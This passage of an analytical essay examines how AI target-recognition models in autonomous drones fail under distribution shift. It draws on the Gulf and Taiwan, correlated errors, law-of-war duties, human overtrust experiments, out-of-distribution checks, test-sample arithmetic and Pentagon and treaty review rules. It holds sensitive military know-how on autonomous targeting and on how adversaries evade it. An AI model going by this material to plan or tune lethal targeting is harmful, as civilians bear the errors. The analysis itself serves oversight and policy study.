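That war was also an unusually favourable test of whether Ukrainian experience applies in other wars, because Iran attacked its neighbours with the Shahed-136, a drone Ukraine had been shooting down for years. Ukraine sent anti-drone specialists to four Middle Eastern countries in March, according to The Straits Times' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies’ AI models*. On 12 March, less than two weeks after the war began, Ukrainian operators intercepted several Shaheds aimed at oil infrastructure in Dubai, Intelligence Online reported.

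The difficulties came more from the surroundings than from the drone. Gulf airspace is crowded with civil, commercial and military aircraft, which makes Shaheds hard to pick out. Operators in the United Arab Emirates lacked the right tools for detection and coordination, and sometimes launched too many interceptors, firing them "on sight". This resembles the label shift on the edge of a city, because the Shahed looks the same as it did over Ukraine but far more of the other objects in the sky are harmless.

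Accounts differ on how much equipment Gulf militaries were missing. Agris Kipurs, co-founder of the Latvian company that makes the Blaze interceptor, told The National that countries such as the UAE already have the necessary sensors. Intelligence Online reported that Gulf militaries lacked the network of acoustic sensors, data fusion and electronic warfare that Ukrainian interceptors depend on. Kipurs was selling a product. His claim may still hold for Blaze, which relies on a ground radar for its first approach, but not for other interceptors.

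Blaze was also "battlefield-tested" only in a limited sense, because the company tested its ability to find and chase airborne targets in Ukraine without live warheads. Neither report gives the accuracy of any recognition model over the Gulf. The successful interceptions therefore show that trained crews can bring their skills to a new theatre within days, but they are weak evidence that a model could work in a new theatre without those crews.

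### Ukrainian data in the Pacific

A war over Taiwan would be a harder test, because both the targets and the setting would change. China would use its own ships, vehicles and jamming equipment, and much of the fighting would be at sea. Defense.info's *The Learning Wars* notes that forest covers 60 to 90 percent of many Pacific countries, compared with 17 percent of Ukraine, and that heavy tropical vegetation makes drone sensors less effective. Typhoons can stop operations. Enabled Intelligence's claim to cover "every terrain type", which RBC-Ukraine also reported, cannot be literally true, because Ukraine has no tropical jungle.

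*From the Steppes of Ukraine to the Shores of Formosa* (2025), from HCSS, a research centre in The Hague, warns of a similar problem with broader military lessons, which usually turn out either too generic to be useful or too specific to apply when carried from one war to another. Generic lessons may still be useful for recognition models. A network that has learned from Ukrainian footage how small, blurred vehicles look from above would probably need fewer images from a new conflict than one trained only on civilian photographs. Nobody seems to have published a test of this on Pacific imagery.

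Ukraine's methods may carry over to other conflicts better than its models. An army can adopt Ukraine's annotation standards, secure training platform and frequent updates without assuming that Taiwan looks like Donbas. *Adaptation War* (2025), by the American policy group SCSP, recommends a centre for military lessons in the Indo-Pacific and "translation mechanisms" to adapt lessons from Ukraine to other theatres. Buzzard likewise wants American and Ukrainian soldiers and companies to learn from one another continually. Both proposals could shorten retraining delays, but an army would still need local data before it could retrain its first model.

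Breaking Defense (2023) published an early warning that China's armed forces were also watching the war in Ukraine and could have countermeasures ready for whatever the United States learned from it. In a war with China, the first countermeasure might then appear on the first day, instead of after eight weeks as in the example, and it might be one that no Ukrainian drone has filmed.

Taiwan and its partners can collect some of the data they need in peacetime by filming local roads, harbours, fishing boats and forests in every season. Testing a model on this footage would show how well it works against local backgrounds and around civilian traffic. But they can't film in advance how Chinese crews will alter their vehicles after the first losses. Even the peacetime work may be slow, because Taiwan's armed forces are only beginning to adopt AI. War on the Rocks' *Taiwan’s Tech Hurdles Threaten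 Military Capability and Potential Coalition Defense* reviewed Taiwanese defence writing on AI adoption and found six barriers, including how the armed forces handle their data.

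## Why these errors are worse in a weapon

Retraining on local footage can correct a model after the first weeks of a war, but it cannot undo any mistaken killings in those weeks. In most civilian uses, an error caused by distribution shift does little harm and is easy to notice. If a photo app labels a tractor as a tank, the user changes the label, and the developer gains a correct example to train on. If a drone makes the same error, it may kill the driver, and the developer may never learn of the mistake.

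### Finding out who died

On 10 November 2026, an air strike in northern Somalia killed two men who, according to a relative, were collecting frankincense. Anews' *US-UAE covert drone strikes in Somalia reportedly killed civilians* (2026), a summary of a Guardian investigation, reports that nobody has claimed responsibility. US Africa Command said it had not conducted a strike that day, and the United Arab Emirates, whose drones reportedly operate in the area, did not answer questions. There is no sign that AI chose the target, but if it had, the attacker could easily have recorded the strike as a success, and a later model could be trained on that record.

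Official admissions can come too late to help developers. The United States did not accept until August 2026 that it had killed more than 140 civilians in two strikes in Yemen the year before, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026). A developer who retrained a model every month would have released several versions in the meantime. Overton's *Autonomous military targeting* (2026) criticises the UK Ministry of Defence for failing to record civilian harm. This failure matters more now that British companies are to train models on Ukrainian data.

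Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* points out that investigators in Zaporizhzhia could learn what the Russian drone had been trained to attack only because its computing module was not encrypted. Encryption stops an enemy from copying a model, but it would also have hidden this evidence.

Errors on civilians may also count for little in training. If civilians appear in 2 percent of the images, a model could get every one of those images wrong and still be 98 percent accurate. Developers can give the civilian images more weight, but this does not make them more varied. An army uses a limited range of vehicles, while civilians in a war zone may travel by tractor, bus, bicycle or handcart, or on foot carrying their belongings.

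### When every drone makes the same mistake

Suppose an army carries out 1,000 engagements, each with a 2 percent chance of hitting the wrong target. If the errors are independent, meaning that one does not make another more likely, about 20 engagements hit the wrong target. The standard deviation, which measures the usual spread around the average, is √(1,000 × 0.02 × 0.98), or about 4.

Now suppose all 1,000 drones run the same model over the same front in the same week. They have a 10 percent chance of meeting a condition the model was not trained on, such as the first snow, in which case it gets 20 percent of targets wrong. Otherwise it makes no errors. The average is still 20 errors, but the actual number is either zero or about 200.

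For n engagements with an error rate p, the general formula is

variance = n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

where ρ is the correlation between any two errors, and the standard deviation is the square root of the variance. Independent errors have a ρ of 0. In the second case ρ is about 0.18, which raises the standard deviation from 4 to 60. More drones would not average the errors out, because they would all meet the same snow.

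A good record is also weak evidence of reliability when errors are shared. If each batch of 1,000 engagements has an independent 10 percent risk of a shared error, an army has a 59 percent chance of completing five batches, or 5,000 engagements, without one.

However, shared errors are easier to stop if someone notices them. In the bad case, an army that checked its first 50 strikes and then grounded the drones would have made about 10 wrong attacks instead of 200. A pause would achieve little if the errors were independent, because they would have no common cause to find. But an army can only stop in time if it quickly learns who was in the vehicles it hit.

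Identical copies of a model give the same answer to the same image, so they make the same errors. People can share errors too, for instance by relying on the same outdated record, as in Minab. But crews differ in experience and caution, and one that becomes suspicious can warn the others.

### What the law of war requires

Several legal duties depend on recognising targets correctly. The main rules are in a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not joined the protocol but accepts many of its rules.

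The principle of distinction requires attackers to tell civilians from combatants, and civilian objects from military objectives, and to attack only the military ones. An object is a military objective only if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage at the time. A tank qualifies by its nature, which a camera can record. A farm lorry may qualify only by its use, such as carrying shells, which an image from above will often not show. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting, so the right label for a person can change within minutes.

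The duty of precaution requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and to call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not. But according to the International Committee of the Red Cross's definition, as reported by Hindustan Times, the user of an autonomous weapon does not choose or even know the specific target. Before launch, the user can verify only general things, such as who is likely to be in the area and how well the model works in such places. After launch, nobody who notices a mistake can call back a drone that has no radio link.

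Attackers must also refrain from an attack if they expect the civilian harm to be excessive compared with the military advantage. A model with no category for civilians cannot help with this judgement, even if it correctly identifies a tank beside them.

If there is doubt about whether a person is a civilian, attackers must treat that person as one. A similar presumption protects objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship. It is less clear whether this presumption protects a type of lorry that both farmers and soldiers drive.

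### Doubt when a model is confidently wrong

A developer could try to turn the rule on doubt into a confidence threshold, so that a drone holds fire whenever its score is below, say, 0.95. The treaty gives no percentage, so someone would have to choose one. More seriously, a high score may mean very little in unfamiliar conditions. For example, the experimental US Air Force program's confidence was about 90 percent while most of its calls were wrong.

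In a 2026 paper, Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, argues that neither operators nor current systems can reliably identify such errors in real time. *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields*, a 2021 Popular Science article on a United Nations research report, says that if tests show a camera confuses trees with people, soldiers can watch for that mistake, but they have no reason to suspect one that never came up in testing. The article describes a company's video demonstrating software that could supposedly tell military vehicles from civilian ones. The video showed a person in a car park and a tree marked as identical targets.

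Missy Cummings expects AI weapons to handle uncertainty poorly and have hidden failure modes, as self-driving cars do. In *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons*, Cummings (2026) recommends strict governance and real-world testing instead of a ban.

It makes more sense to judge doubt by what the commander knows than by the model's score. If developers have tested a model only in forests and the commander is sending it to a desert city, there is reason to doubt all its classifications, even those with a score of 0.99. On this interpretation, which is not settled law, the presumption of civilian status would rule out letting the drones choose among people there until someone had tested the model in similar conditions. Armed forces could reply that commanders always act on incomplete information and that the law requires only what is feasible. That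 defence is reasonable when someone has measured the error rate and found it small, but much weaker when nobody has measured it.

### What a human check can catch

A common safeguard is to have a person confirm each target. Experiments suggest this works much better when the person can check the software's answer independently.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, showed people eight images in quick succession, each marked as containing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to recall which mark it had. A robot, which had told them beforehand that it could be wrong, agreed or disagreed at random, and participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. When the robot disagreed, they changed their answer 58 percent of the time in a laboratory experiment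 with 135 people, and 67 percent of the time in an online one with 423. Their accuracy after the robot disagreed was 54 and 41 percent, down from initial averages of 72 and 65 percent.

Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that their memory test did not resemble real military procedures. Their participants were also not chosen for military experience. In *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 university-educated members of the public of about the same age. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail. They then received advice that they believed came from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

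In the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong answer suggested by the AI in 3.9 percent of trials, compared with 9.0 percent for the public. These percentages include trials in which the AI's advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8 and 18 percent. Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials. Judging by the number of trials, however, that figure appears to include people whose first answer already matched the advice, so it is poor evidence of distrust.

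The difference between the two studies may come partly from the cadets' training and partly from the tasks. Kahn and colleagues' participants could compare the aircraft with a guide, while Holbrook and colleagues' participants had nothing left to check. An operator who sees only the same blurred, ten-pixel-long image of a vehicle as the model is closer to the position of Holbrook and colleagues' participants. An operator who also has a second drone overhead, or a report from troops nearby, can catch more of the model's errors.

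Experts doing their own work seem less prone to overtrust. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of overtrust and four without. All four used experts on realistic tasks. Three of the nine also did, and they found much weaker effects. Experts can still overtrust, though. In *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021), five experts overseeing drones accepted a false detection of a person. Explanations from the software made overtrust worse.

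Tiredness can further weaken human checks. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* tested people who searched for undersea threats using software that pointed out possible targets. The software did not improve detection when people were alert, and when they were tired, they became more confident in their false alarms.

Operators also often have little time to decide. When a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet in 2003, the operator had less than ten seconds, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation. The army then put its launchers on standby, so that a person would have to take a deliberate step before they fired. In a second incident, launchers shot down another friendly aircraft after an officer ordered them back to ready to prepare, without realising or remembering that this would make them fire automatically.

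The group wants US law to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks. It would exempt time-critical defensive systems, which probably include Patriot, the proposal's main example. Five seconds is also a short time, and the group calls it a minimum that cannot guarantee good oversight.

Commanders can also weaken a check by ordering staff to trust the software more than its accuracy warrants. Kahn and colleagues think the use of Israel's Lavender system reflected the confidence levels commanders accepted. They also think early reports that checks on the system lasted only seconds were probably wrong.

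An operator cannot confirm a target once the link to the drone is gone. Americans for Responsible Innovation considers jamming the strongest military argument for autonomy, because a drone that needs no link can continue its mission. But without a link, nobody can stop the drone if it picks the wrong target. With lock-on, a person can at least choose the target before the link fails.

### Comparing autonomous weapons with people

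People also make terrible mistakes without AI. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after the ship's combat system had correctly identified it as civilian, according to Kahn and colleagues. Shabibi reports that a US strike in Somalia in September 2016, more than a year before Maven arrived there, killed up to 22 friendly troops.

Some targets are also much easier to identify correctly than others. Few civilian objects look like a warship at sea or a radar station in open country, and planners can check such targets against several sources before launch. A model that is unsafe on a city road might do well against these targets, as long as the information about them is current.

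Better guidance could also reduce civilian harm, because drones that miss may explode near people. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, says its targeting module raises hit rates by a factor of two to five, according to Hindustan Times. That figure comes from the module's seller and covers only guidance.

In a hypothetical comparison, a person chooses a military target 95 percent of the time and software does so 85 percent of the time. The drone hits what it is aimed at 30 percent of the time when a person steers it and 75 percent of the time when software does.

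| Drones needed to hit 100 military vehicles | Launched | Wrong targets hit | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person chooses, person steers | 351 | 5 | 246 |
| Software chooses, software steers | 157 | 18 | 39 |
| Person chooses, software steers | 140 | 5 | 35 |

The fully autonomous drone hits more wrong targets than the one flown by hand but misses far less often. If more than about 6 percent of misses do as much harm to civilians as hitting a wrong target, the autonomous drone does less harm overall. The third option, in which a person chooses the target and software guides the drone to it, is better than both because it keeps the benefit of guidance and avoids the software's worse choices. It isn't always available, because jamming may cut the link before a person can see the target. The army might then use artillery or not attack at all.

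To decide whether autonomous target selection is safer, researchers would need to compare it with the best alternative available to the same army, against the same kinds of target in the same theatre. They would need to count the civilians harmed, including by missed shots, for each military target destroyed, and identify who was hit without relying on the attacker's own labels. They would also need separate results for each condition, because an average of 20 wrong attacks could mean a one-in-ten chance of 200 and otherwise none. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

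Even that would not determine how many civilians die in total, because an army that can attack more cheaply or quickly may attack more often. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) reports figures from Shabibi's investigation for the two years before and after Maven's arrival in Somalia. Alleged US strikes rose from 64 to 153, and the minimum number of civilians killed rose from 25 to 79. Deaths per strike rose by about a third, so most of the increase in deaths came from there being more strikes. President Trump had also loosened the rules for strikes in part of the country shortly before Maven arrived, so we can't tell from these figures how much of either increase was due to Maven.

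## Detecting unfamiliar conditions and testing updated models

An army that lets software choose targets can try to make it hold fire in conditions its model has not learned to handle. Some safeguards work during the mission, stopping the weapon when a scene looks unfamiliar or when the weapon leaves a set area. Others apply earlier, when testers decide whether a model or its latest update is good enough to use.

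### Correcting the model's confidence

The simplest safeguard is a confidence threshold, which relies on good calibration. Networks are often overconfident. One correction, temperature scaling, divides a network's raw scores by a number T before turning them into probabilities. Suppose an image gets a raw score of 4 for "military" and 2 for "civilian". The confidence in "military" is then

1 / (1 + e^(−(4 − 2)/T))

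which is 88 percent when T is 1 and 73 percent when T is 2. The answer is still "military", but the image no longer passes a threshold of 80 percent. Developers pick the T that makes confidence match accuracy on a set of labelled images.

That value of T suits the conditions in those images. If the model is less accurate on a new front, it needs a different T, and finding it requires labelled images from that front. Sikar and Garcez (2024), in *Evaluation of autonomous systems under data distribution shifts*, cite experiments by Ovadia and colleagues in which accuracy and confidence both degraded on rotated or shifted images. Ensembles, which combine several separately trained networks, performed better. When the networks' outputs differ, their combined confidence falls, which gives some warning. But networks trained on the same footage may have learned the same shortcut, in which case they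 will all give the same wrong answer.

### Scoring how unfamiliar an image is

Developers can also score how far each image is from the training data. One method compares the features that the network computes for a new image with those of its training images. With a single feature, the score for each class is

((f − μ) / σ)²

where f is the new image's value, μ is the class average and σ is the standard deviation. If the tanks in the training images average 10 with a standard deviation of 2, an image with a value of 16 scores 9, well outside the usual range. If the standard deviation were 6, the same image would score 1, and nothing would seem odd. The full version, based on the Mahalanobis distance, does this for many features at once and keeps the score for the closest class.

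This method detects only differences that the network's features capture. A network trained to tell tanks from howitzers may ignore whatever distinguishes a tractor from both, so a tractor's features can resemble a tank's. Another approach adds an "other" category, but it works best for objects that resemble the examples developers put in it.

Sikar and Garcez tested a cruder measure in a driving simulator. They brightened or darkened images by up to 120 steps on a scale from 0 to 255, and measured how much each image's mix of brightness levels still overlapped with the original's. The network steered well at small shifts, reached its limit between 40 and 80 steps, and no longer followed the road at 120. They propose finding this limit by experiment, then stopping the vehicle or handing control to a person whenever the images pass the limit.

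Choosing the limit is difficult because ordinary scenes differ too. On a scale where 1 means complete overlap, two pairs of frames from the same simulated road scored 0.83 and 0.80 before any change. Brightening by 40 steps lowered the first pair to 0.63 and the second to 0.37, so a cut-off of 0.5 would have stopped the car only in the second case. The measure also does not account for where things are in the picture. Replacing an army truck with a civilian one of the same colour would hardly affect it.

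No army seems to have published how often such flags miss unfamiliar targets. A simple confidence threshold can work very badly. The experimental US Air Force program's confidence was about 90 percent, so a threshold of 80 percent would probably have stopped few of its errors. Newer methods may work better.

Even a perfect score for how unfamiliar an image looks would miss concept shift, such as a captured tank with a new crew, and label shift, such as a sudden rise in civilian traffic, because the images still look familiar.

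### Holding fire

When an image fails one of these checks, the weapon can abstain, meaning it neither classifies the target nor attacks. Suppose a model is wrong about 2 percent of familiar vehicles and 30 percent of unfamiliar ones, and a check makes it abstain on 5 percent of the familiar vehicles and 60 percent of the unfamiliar ones. Suppose also that, within each group, the check is no more likely to flag images the model gets wrong than images it gets right.

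| 1,000 vehicles | Vehicles classified | Wrong calls | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 familiar, 200 unfamiliar, no flag | 1,000 | 76 | 7.6% |
| The same vehicles, with the flag | 840 | 39 | 4.7% |
| All unfamiliar, no flag | 1,000 | 300 | 30% |
| All unfamiliar, with the flag | 400 | 120 | 30% |

On the mixed front, the flag removes almost half the errors. In a new theatre where everything is unfamiliar, it reduces the number of calls, but the remaining calls are wrong just as often as before.

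Counting flags over many vehicles works much better. The system would flag about 5 of the first 100 vehicles on a familiar front and about 60 in the new theatre. If it shut down after 20 flags in those 100 vehicles, it would almost always catch the new theatre and almost never shut down by mistake, even though the flag misses two in five unfamiliar vehicles. The 100 vehicles would have to come from different scenes, since frames of one convoy would mostly repeat each other. A drone on a one-way flight rarely sees that many vehicles before it strikes, so reconnaissance drones would have to make the count first.

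If a drone abstains from firing when it detects an unfamiliar outline, enemy crews who learn this will alter their vehicles' outlines to avoid attack. Commanders will then be tempted to let the drone fire on less familiar shapes, which also puts civilians in unfamiliar vehicles at greater risk.

Handing the decision to a person works better for a car than for a drone, because a car can usually pull over and wait. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that a drone without a link to an operator has no human fail-safe. It can only continue or abort, and aborting may mean losing the drone, because a small attack drone may not have enough battery to return.

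### Limits on place and time

Some limits do not require the model to recognise that conditions have changed. The US Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a time frame and area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get more input from an operator. When the communications link is down, it must end the engagement.

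A weapon needs only a clock and its position to enforce such limits. Suppose reconnaissance finds no civilians on a stretch of road, but civilian vehicles then start using it at a rate of two an hour. A drone will encounter one on average if it searches for half an hour, and 12 if it searches for six hours. A short search also leaves less time for a convoy to withdraw or for the weather to worsen.

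Jamming can cause errors in a drone's estimate of its position, so an area limit is only as reliable as the drone's navigation. A limit also doesn't help when operators choose the area badly. In Zaporizhzhia, operators had reportedly picked the petrol station themselves, so any boundary they drew would have included it.

Operating limits are most useful when they match the conditions testers have checked. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, co-written by staff of the Pentagon's AI office, defines assurance as grounds for confidence in a system only while it operates within its defined scope, but someone still has to find out how large that scope is.

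### Testing on places and seasons left out of training

Colijn and Podar note that developers commonly split a dataset at random into training and test images. When the footage comes from one war, the same villages and cameras appear in both sets, so the test score overstates how well the model would work elsewhere. In the ATRNet-STAR radar tests, for example, performance dropped steeply on new scenes.

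Developers can get a better estimate by leaving a whole group of images out of training. For example, a developer with footage from five regions could train the model five times, each time leaving out a different region and then testing the model on footage from that region.

| Region left out of training | Accuracy there |
|---|---|
| Forest | 88% |
| Farmland | 87% |
| Steppe | 84% |
| Suburbs | 70% |
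| Coast | 61% |

The average is 78 percent, compared with perhaps 95 percent on a random split. The low scores are as useful as the average, because the army can use them to identify where it needs more data or should not use the model. Americans for Responsible Innovation gives the example that a model trained on overhead images of Houston would not do well on Russian or German landscapes. Testing the model on randomly held-out images of Houston could not have revealed this.

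The same method works for seasons, sensors and time periods. Leaving all winter flights out of training and testing on them shows how well a model trained on summer flights works in snow. Doing the same with one type of camera shows how well the model might work after a change of supplier. To estimate how quickly a model becomes outdated, the developer can train it on footage up to June and test it on July, August and September separately. This test is the closest to real use because an army always trains on past data, and the later footage includes any countermeasures that appeared in those months.

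A new theatre usually changes several conditions at once, so a test that leaves only one of them out of the training data still overestimates how well the model will perform. The developer can instead leave out all winter and all coastal images, then test on winter images of the coast. This requires a lot of data. If winter makes up a quarter of the images and the coast a fifth of each season's, only 60 percent remain for training and 5 percent for the test.

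If developers keep adjusting the model until it does well on held-out footage from the coast, that footage becomes a validation set and is no longer an independent test. Also, however developers divide Ukrainian footage, it can't show how a model would do in a jungle.

### How many error-free trials are enough

A model with a true error rate of 1 percent has a 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent, chance of making no errors in 300 independent trials. Testers who see no errors in 300 trials can therefore be about 95 percent confident that the rate is below 1 percent. If they see no errors in n trials, they can have the same confidence that the rate is below about 3/n. If they see one error, they need about 473 trials to be as confident that the rate is below 1 percent.

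The trials must be independent. Suppose the 300 images show only 30 trucks, ten images each, and the errors on any two images of the same truck have a correlation of 0.5. The test is then worth about

300 / (1 + (10 − 1) × 0.5) = 55

independent trials, which support an error rate a little over 5 percent. If the images all come from one morning, the test may be worth even less.

The result also holds only for the conditions in the test. To support a rate below 1 percent in each of ten conditions, such as snow, fog, dusk and city traffic, testers need 300 trials in each, or 3,000 for every update. If they spread 300 trials over the ten conditions, each gets 30, which supports only a rate below about 10 percent. Four seasons, five kinds of terrain and three cameras make 60 combinations, which would need 18,000 trials.

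A test that allows no errors would also reject most good models. A model with a true error rate of 0.1 percent, a tenth of the allowed rate, has only about a 5 percent chance of passing all 3,000 trials. If the testers allow one error in each condition and run 473 trials in each, its chance of passing rises to about 42 percent, but the test grows to 4,730 trials.

For some uses, a 1 percent error rate is too high. In the earlier example at the edge of a city, where only 2 percent of vehicles were military, the false-positive rate had to fall to about 0.24 percent to restore the precision the model had at the front line. Supporting that figure takes about 1,250 error-free trials on civilian vehicles.

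The same arithmetic applies to whole regions. If developers hold out five regions and the model does well in all of them, they have only five trials for predicting how it will do in a sixth. Five successes cannot rule out that the model would fail in up to 45 percent of similar regions, and adding a million images from the same five would not lower that figure.

*Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) argues that the usual US scale for judging whether technology is ready doesn't measure how well a model handles inputs unlike its training data. The scale runs from 1, when researchers have observed the basic principles, to 9, when a system has been proven in operation. A model can reach level 7 with a prototype demonstration in an operational environment and still fail on unfamiliar inputs. Browne and Bailey accept that testing an AI system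 may take thousands of simulated sorties or test cases and slow deployment, but they think the possible consequences of failure in combat justify the delay.

Simulated trials cost less than flights, and tests on recorded footage cost even less. But a simulated trial cannot reveal that a model fails on a kind of mud the programmers left out. In *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI*, Cummings (2026) warns that relying on simulation alone could lead to catastrophic oversights, and calls for physical test ranges.

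### Weekly updates and slow approval

If each condition takes 300 trials, an army that updates a model every week and tests it in ten conditions needs 156,000 trials a year. A computer can run 3,000 recorded images through a model in minutes, so the main burden is collecting and labelling new images and carrying out the flight tests that recordings cannot replace. Each update also takes time to approve.

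The Pentagon has tried to shorten that time for counter-drone systems. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, a memo that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026 sets a 10-day target for legal reviews, starting when reviewers have the information they need. The memo also tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. If approvers judge from test results that the risk is low or manageable, they are to issue interim or time-limited approvals.

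Even ten days is longer than a weekly cycle. In the earlier example with a new countermeasure every eight weeks, ten more days of delay would lower average accuracy by about 6 percentage points. Skipping the check can do more harm. If a bad update raised the false-positive rate from 1 to 5 percent and the drones encountered 1,000 civilian vehicles before anyone noticed, they would attack about 40 more of those vehicles.

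Once a system has passed a safety review for one configuration and purpose, the memo allows the armed services to review it again only after a material change that adds a new risk, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. This rule makes sense for a radio or a launcher, but for a learned model it is unclear whether new weights count as a new configuration, or whether moving the same weights from Texas to the Gulf counts as a material change. The memo covers only counter-drone systems and does not change the rules on how forces may use them.

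An update needs less testing where the new model rarely disagrees with the old one. On any set of images, the new model can make at most as many errors as the old one plus the number of images on which the two disagree. If an update changes the answer on 0.5 percent of footage from approved conditions, its error rate there can be at most 0.5 percentage points higher. Testers can calculate this limit without labeling any images, then concentrate on the disagreements. This method does not work for the vehicles that the update is supposed to help the model recognize, because the two models should disagree on those.

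An army can also run the new model for a week on drones whose operators still choose every target, then compare the model's choices with theirs. This delays autonomous use, but operators can still benefit from the model during the test. The comparison provides evidence from the current front, though operators sometimes choose wrongly too.

### What the Pentagon's directive requires

Directive 3000.09 requires realistic testing against adversaries who adapt and take feasible countermeasures. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before use. The main exemptions cover weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected, and supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming objects. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review if there is an urgent military need.

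Several of its rules deal with changing conditions. Before a weapon enters service, officials must verify that someone is monitoring for changes in the environment, the data inputs and how forces use the weapon. Any change to the system after initial operational testing requires further testing to make sure that critical safety features still work. A modified weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those that officials approved. A model trained for Europe and sent to the Pacific could therefore need a new review even if its code is unchanged.

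The directive also requires proof that developers can reprogram the system fast enough to correct unintended behaviour, so it was clearly written with frequent updates in mind. It sets no maximum error rate or number of trials, and it doesn't define "substantially". Simmons-Edler and colleagues criticise it for not explaining how often to re-evaluate models that keep learning. They also relay warnings, including from within the defence industry, that some weapons may enter service without rigorous review. Outsiders can't easily check this, because the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the reviews, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

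The Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, surveyed ten officials in charge of ten military AI projects, including target recognition. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Four said their project's requirements did not match the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI. The sample is small, ten of more than 300 projects, and some of those ten were at an early stage. The office that helps teach the responsible AI principles had filled three of its ten posts by February.

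On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline passed in early September. On 16 September, Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) still described the 2023 version as the rule, and there has been no public sign of a new one since. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that congressional Democrats fear the revision will weaken safety protocols and human input.

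A US targeting doctrine approved in April states that the speed of war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. In June, however, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the directive's review process into law and set criteria for testing, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The bill would also create a repository of failures and near misses, which could give developers some of the evidence that battlefield archives lack. The Pentagon's operational test office would have to check the weapons, though the administration had proposed cutting the office's budget by two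 thirds.

### When retraining makes a new weapon

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that also contains the main targeting rules, requires each party to determine whether international law would prohibit the use, in some or all circumstances, of any new weapon it studies, develops, acquires or adopts. Reviewers consider, among other things, whether an attacker can direct the weapon at a specific military target. States do the reviews themselves, and the treaty doesn't set a testing standard or require them to publish the results. The United States is not a party, but its Directive 3000.09 also requires legal reviews, including for modifications.

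A reviewer can examine a conventional shell's design and test its accuracy, and neither changes much for years. When a weapon chooses targets with a learned model, the model's error rate can change with every update. Article 36 does not say when a retrained model counts as a new weapon.

Arguably, every retraining requires a new review, because it changes how the weapon selects targets. With weekly updates, each model would need 52 reviews a year, and a team with a hundred small models would need 5,200, so many that the reviews would probably become a formality.

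Reviewing only substantial changes, as the directive does, is more practical, but someone has to decide which changes are substantial before the tests are complete. The size of a change is a poor guide. The thermal drone detector described earlier lost far more of what it had learned in the round of training that changed its weights less.

A compromise is to approve a model together with the process for updating it. The legal review would set the target types, permitted conditions and minimum test scores, and updates within those limits would need no further legal review. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* similarly calls for revalidation at regular intervals or after particular events. This approach relies on tests that cover only the conditions testers thought to include, but a lawyer reviewing each update separately would rely on the same tests.

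Focusing on retraining can also hide the bigger risk, which is that an unchanged model can become much less accurate when the fighting moves to a city. Since Article 36 covers use "in some or all circumstances", a careful review would list the circumstances it covers, and using the weapon outside them would call for a new review.

### Where the Geneva talks stand

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on arms such as mines and blinding lasers. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (Anews, 2026) reports that before the treaty's November 2026 review conference, a group of government experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument but not on whether it should be binding. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that there is still no internationally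 agreed definition of these weapons.

The conference ended early on 21 November with an agreement to draw up an instrument within two years. The experts will also recommend its legal form, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Most countries wanted a binding agreement, but the United States and Russia opposed one. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the mandate is to "develop" an instrument, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

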